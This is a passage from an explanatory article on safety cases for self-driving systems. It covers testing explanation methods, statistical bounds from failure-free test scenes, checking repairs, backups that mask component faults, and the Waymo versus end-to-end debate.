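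A high miss rate would suggest a systematic weakness, but the cause might not be the colour, because the similar images could also share a pose or a dark background. To test the colour, the expert could change the sweater to blue in each image and run the detector again.

Poretschkin and colleagues also ask developers to test the explanation method itself. For a heatmap, a developer can retrain the model on randomly assigned labels and compare the new maps with the old ones. If they look much the same, the method is probably detecting edges. The catalogue also includes a less helpful check, which is whether the map highlights parts of the image that people consider relevant. A faithful map of the braking car's detector would fail this check because it would highlight the streak, yet Poretschkin and colleagues write elsewhere in the catalogue that explanations should reflect a model's errors.

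The catalogue lets developers skip this work if a lack of transparency could do little harm, as with a door that opens by face recognition, where a guard can look at the person. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a more general reference that describes explainability goals for developers and auditors at each stage of a system's life, including verification and validation.

### Separating cause from frequency

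Suppose the team retrains the detector and runs the car through 3,000 independent scenes that represent the driving it will do. It never brakes for a reflection. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That equals 5% when:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about 0.1% of scenes.

Even if the team also has a convincing explanation of the old failures and a repair that addresses their cause, the bound is still 0.1%, because it depends only on the number of scenes and failures. Engineers may reasonably believe that the true rate is much lower. But if the safety case relies on that belief, it has to justify the explanation and show that no other fault makes the car brake unnecessarily.

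The explanation can still show whether the team tested the right scenes. If wet roads in low sun make up 1% of driving, the 3,000 scenes should include about 30 with that condition, which is too few to conclude much about it.

| Scenes without a failure | What they cover | Upper bound on the failure rate there (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | All driving | 0.1% |
| 30 | Wet roads in low sun | 9.5% |
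| 300 | Wet roads in low sun | 1% |
| 3,000 | Wet roads in low sun | 0.1% |

If 300 extra scenes of wet roads in low sun produced no failures, the team could say that the failure rate in this condition is below about 1%. Since the condition makes up about 1% of driving, it would cause failures in less than about 0.01% of all driving. A random sample would need about 30,000 scenes to include 300 with wet roads in low sun.

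If the team recorded all 3,000 scenes during a dry month, the scenes contain no wet roads. The detector could still fail on half of the wet roads in low sun, and the car would then fail in 0.5% of its driving, five times the supposed limit. The limit would be wrong because the scenes were not representative, even though the formula was correct. Without the explanation, the team might not think to check the weather.

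The scenes also have to be independent. At ten frames a second, 3,000 consecutive frames cover five minutes of one drive, and the detector will tend to make the same mistake in many of them.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-scene test by luck. If the team tests ten such detectors, each on new scenes, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The safety case should therefore report the failed versions as well as the one that passed.

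Test results from before a repair apply to the old detector, and retraining may have introduced new errors in scenes the old detector handled well. Suppose the old detector failed once in 3,000 scenes, which gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on its failure rate. Even if the team has explained that failure and repaired the detector, it can't justify removing the failure from the count and claiming a bound of 0.1% for the repaired version.

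### Checking a repair with the tool that found the fault

If an attribution map first drew attention to the streak but no longer highlights it after retraining, the detector may have stopped using the streak, or it may still use it in a way the map does not show. If the engineer kept adjusting the training until the map looked right, she may have chosen the version with the best-looking map rather than the best repair. The bird classifiers that students edited had a similar problem, because the background came back through concepts that nobody had deleted.

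The engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the repair worked. If it did, the map has a 95% chance of looking clean. If the fault remains in some form, the map still has a 60% chance of looking clean. After seeing a clean map, she should put the probability that the repair worked at:

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60) ≈ 0.79

Suppose she instead pastes streaks into 20 new photographs and gets no boxes. If a remaining fault would produce a box in 10% of such photographs, it would produce none in 20 about 12% of the time. If a successful repair produces no boxes, the probability becomes:

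0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.12) ≈ 0.95

All the inputs are invented, but the second test would usually be better because it measures the behaviour the safety case makes a claim about.

EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. If safety-related work relies on the output without such checks, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, a map used only to choose what to test is acceptable even if it is fairly unreliable, because the test will expose its mistakes. A map used as proof of a repair would need strong evidence of its accuracy. The watermark experiments suggest that such evidence would be hard to provide.

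### Faults that a backup hides

A system can pass a test even when one of its components is badly broken. A backup braked Motional's car for cyclists that its planner could not register. Suppose a safety case for such a car claims that the planner misses 1% of cyclists and that the backup misses 1% of those, so the car fails dangerously in one of every 10,000 encounters. If the planner actually misses every cyclist, only the backup protects them, and the true rate is one in 100.

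A test with 50 cyclists would probably not reveal this, because the backup has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of producing a safe stop for all 50. A test of the planner alone would reveal the fault at the first cyclist.

Hawkins notes that ISO/PAS 8800 requires tests both of the components that can run alone and of the integrated system. Integrated tests cannot replace component tests, because when the car stops in time, they don't show whether the planner or its backup stopped it. In a simulator, engineers can switch off the backup and see what the planner does. On the road, where that would be reckless, they can count each time the backup overrides the planner as a planner failure.

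The Fraunhofer catalogue describes the same arrangement as a problem for explanations. In its example, a monitoring system watches all of a car's modules and can override or disable them. If the monitor behaves erratically, engineers may find it harder to trace a component's decisions, especially when the monitoring rules are too complex to follow. Poretschkin and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that building a component into a larger system does not make it harder to explain. A log that records both the component's output and the command the car carried out would provide much of this evidence.

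### Readable intermediate outputs and independent checks

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues that a safe design needs outputs that engineers can inspect and a separate layer that checks the result. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned vectors and are trained end to end. The model also produces readable outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these to run simulations, evaluate the driving and check the model's output while the car is driving. A separate validation layer on the car verifies each path the model proposes.

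Waymo made the case more forcefully in August 2026. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* warns that a model that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands may fail in ways that are hard to understand, and calls the validation layer "non-negotiable". This layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

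Waymo's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that an undivided model is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Neither the interview nor Waymo's two posts give test results for the systems that fell short.

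Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Axios points out that the industry safety standards Waymo wants favour its biggest advantage, years of testing and driving data, and would be harder for newer rivals to meet. The argument could still be right, but most of the evidence for it comes from Waymo.

It is also unclear how independent Waymo's checks are. The company says its driving model risks "grading its own homework" without a good automated critic. Yet the driving model, the simulator and the critic all derive from the same foundation model, and the part of that model that generates the car's path also generates signals for validating the path. Fixed physical limits provide some independence, but they do not help if the path and the check both rely on the same wrong information about the road.

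Even a small overlap between the driving model's errors and the validation layer's errors can greatly increase the risk. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 situations, and the layer misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million situations. Now suppose 10% of the dangerous paths come from a perception error that also causes the layer to miss them. The layer then misses 10.9% of all dangerous paths, and one gets through about every 92,000 situations, roughly 11 times as often.

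Waymo's model passes a readable list of objects to the part that generates the path, but it also passes learned numbers that nobody can interpret. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether the path depends on a pedestrian it includes. An engineer would still need a component fix to find out.

### The case for judging a system by its results

The opposing position, which its supporters rarely put so strongly, is that a developer can train one network for the whole task and judge it by how it drives. In an interview quoted by Understanding AI, Alex Kendall, head of the British company Wayve, described the traditional method as an attempt to "break down the autonomy problem into a bunch of different components", which engineers then built largely by hand. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy defends end-to-end training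 because human values are difficult to write into code. These are arguments that such systems drive better, and neither man says that outcome tests alone can show they are safe.

One can argue for including crash rates in a safety case because they count every kind of fault, including those that no engineer has thought of. Passengers and pedestrians care whether the car hits anyone, and a car that detects every object correctly can still make a bad decision. A company that tests each module against its own requirements may also miss faults in how the modules work together. Waymo relies on crash rates when it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, and it says that nothing can replace fully autonomous miles.

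Because serious failures are rare, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its car causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would take 75 weeks to cover that distance, and the company would probably retrain the model several times in that period. Miles from earlier versions would then count only if the company could argue in its safety case that the new version is at least as safe.

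Simulation can cover miles much faster than road driving, and Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles. But the safety case has to show that simulated streets produce the same failures as real ones. If the detector classifies wet reflections as people but the simulator does not reproduce those reflections, extra simulated miles will not reveal the fault.

The designs may be more similar in practice than the companies suggest. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its model, although Wayve has published little about how it works. According to the article, Wayve will probably need to add information sources that engineers can test separately, if it has not already. If a company builds a network with no such parts, a regulator could still ask for tests in particular conditions, such as on 300 wet roads in low sun, because these tests do not need readable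 outputs. But if the car brakes for a reflection, the lack of readable outputs will make it harder for its engineers to learn which other conditions to test.
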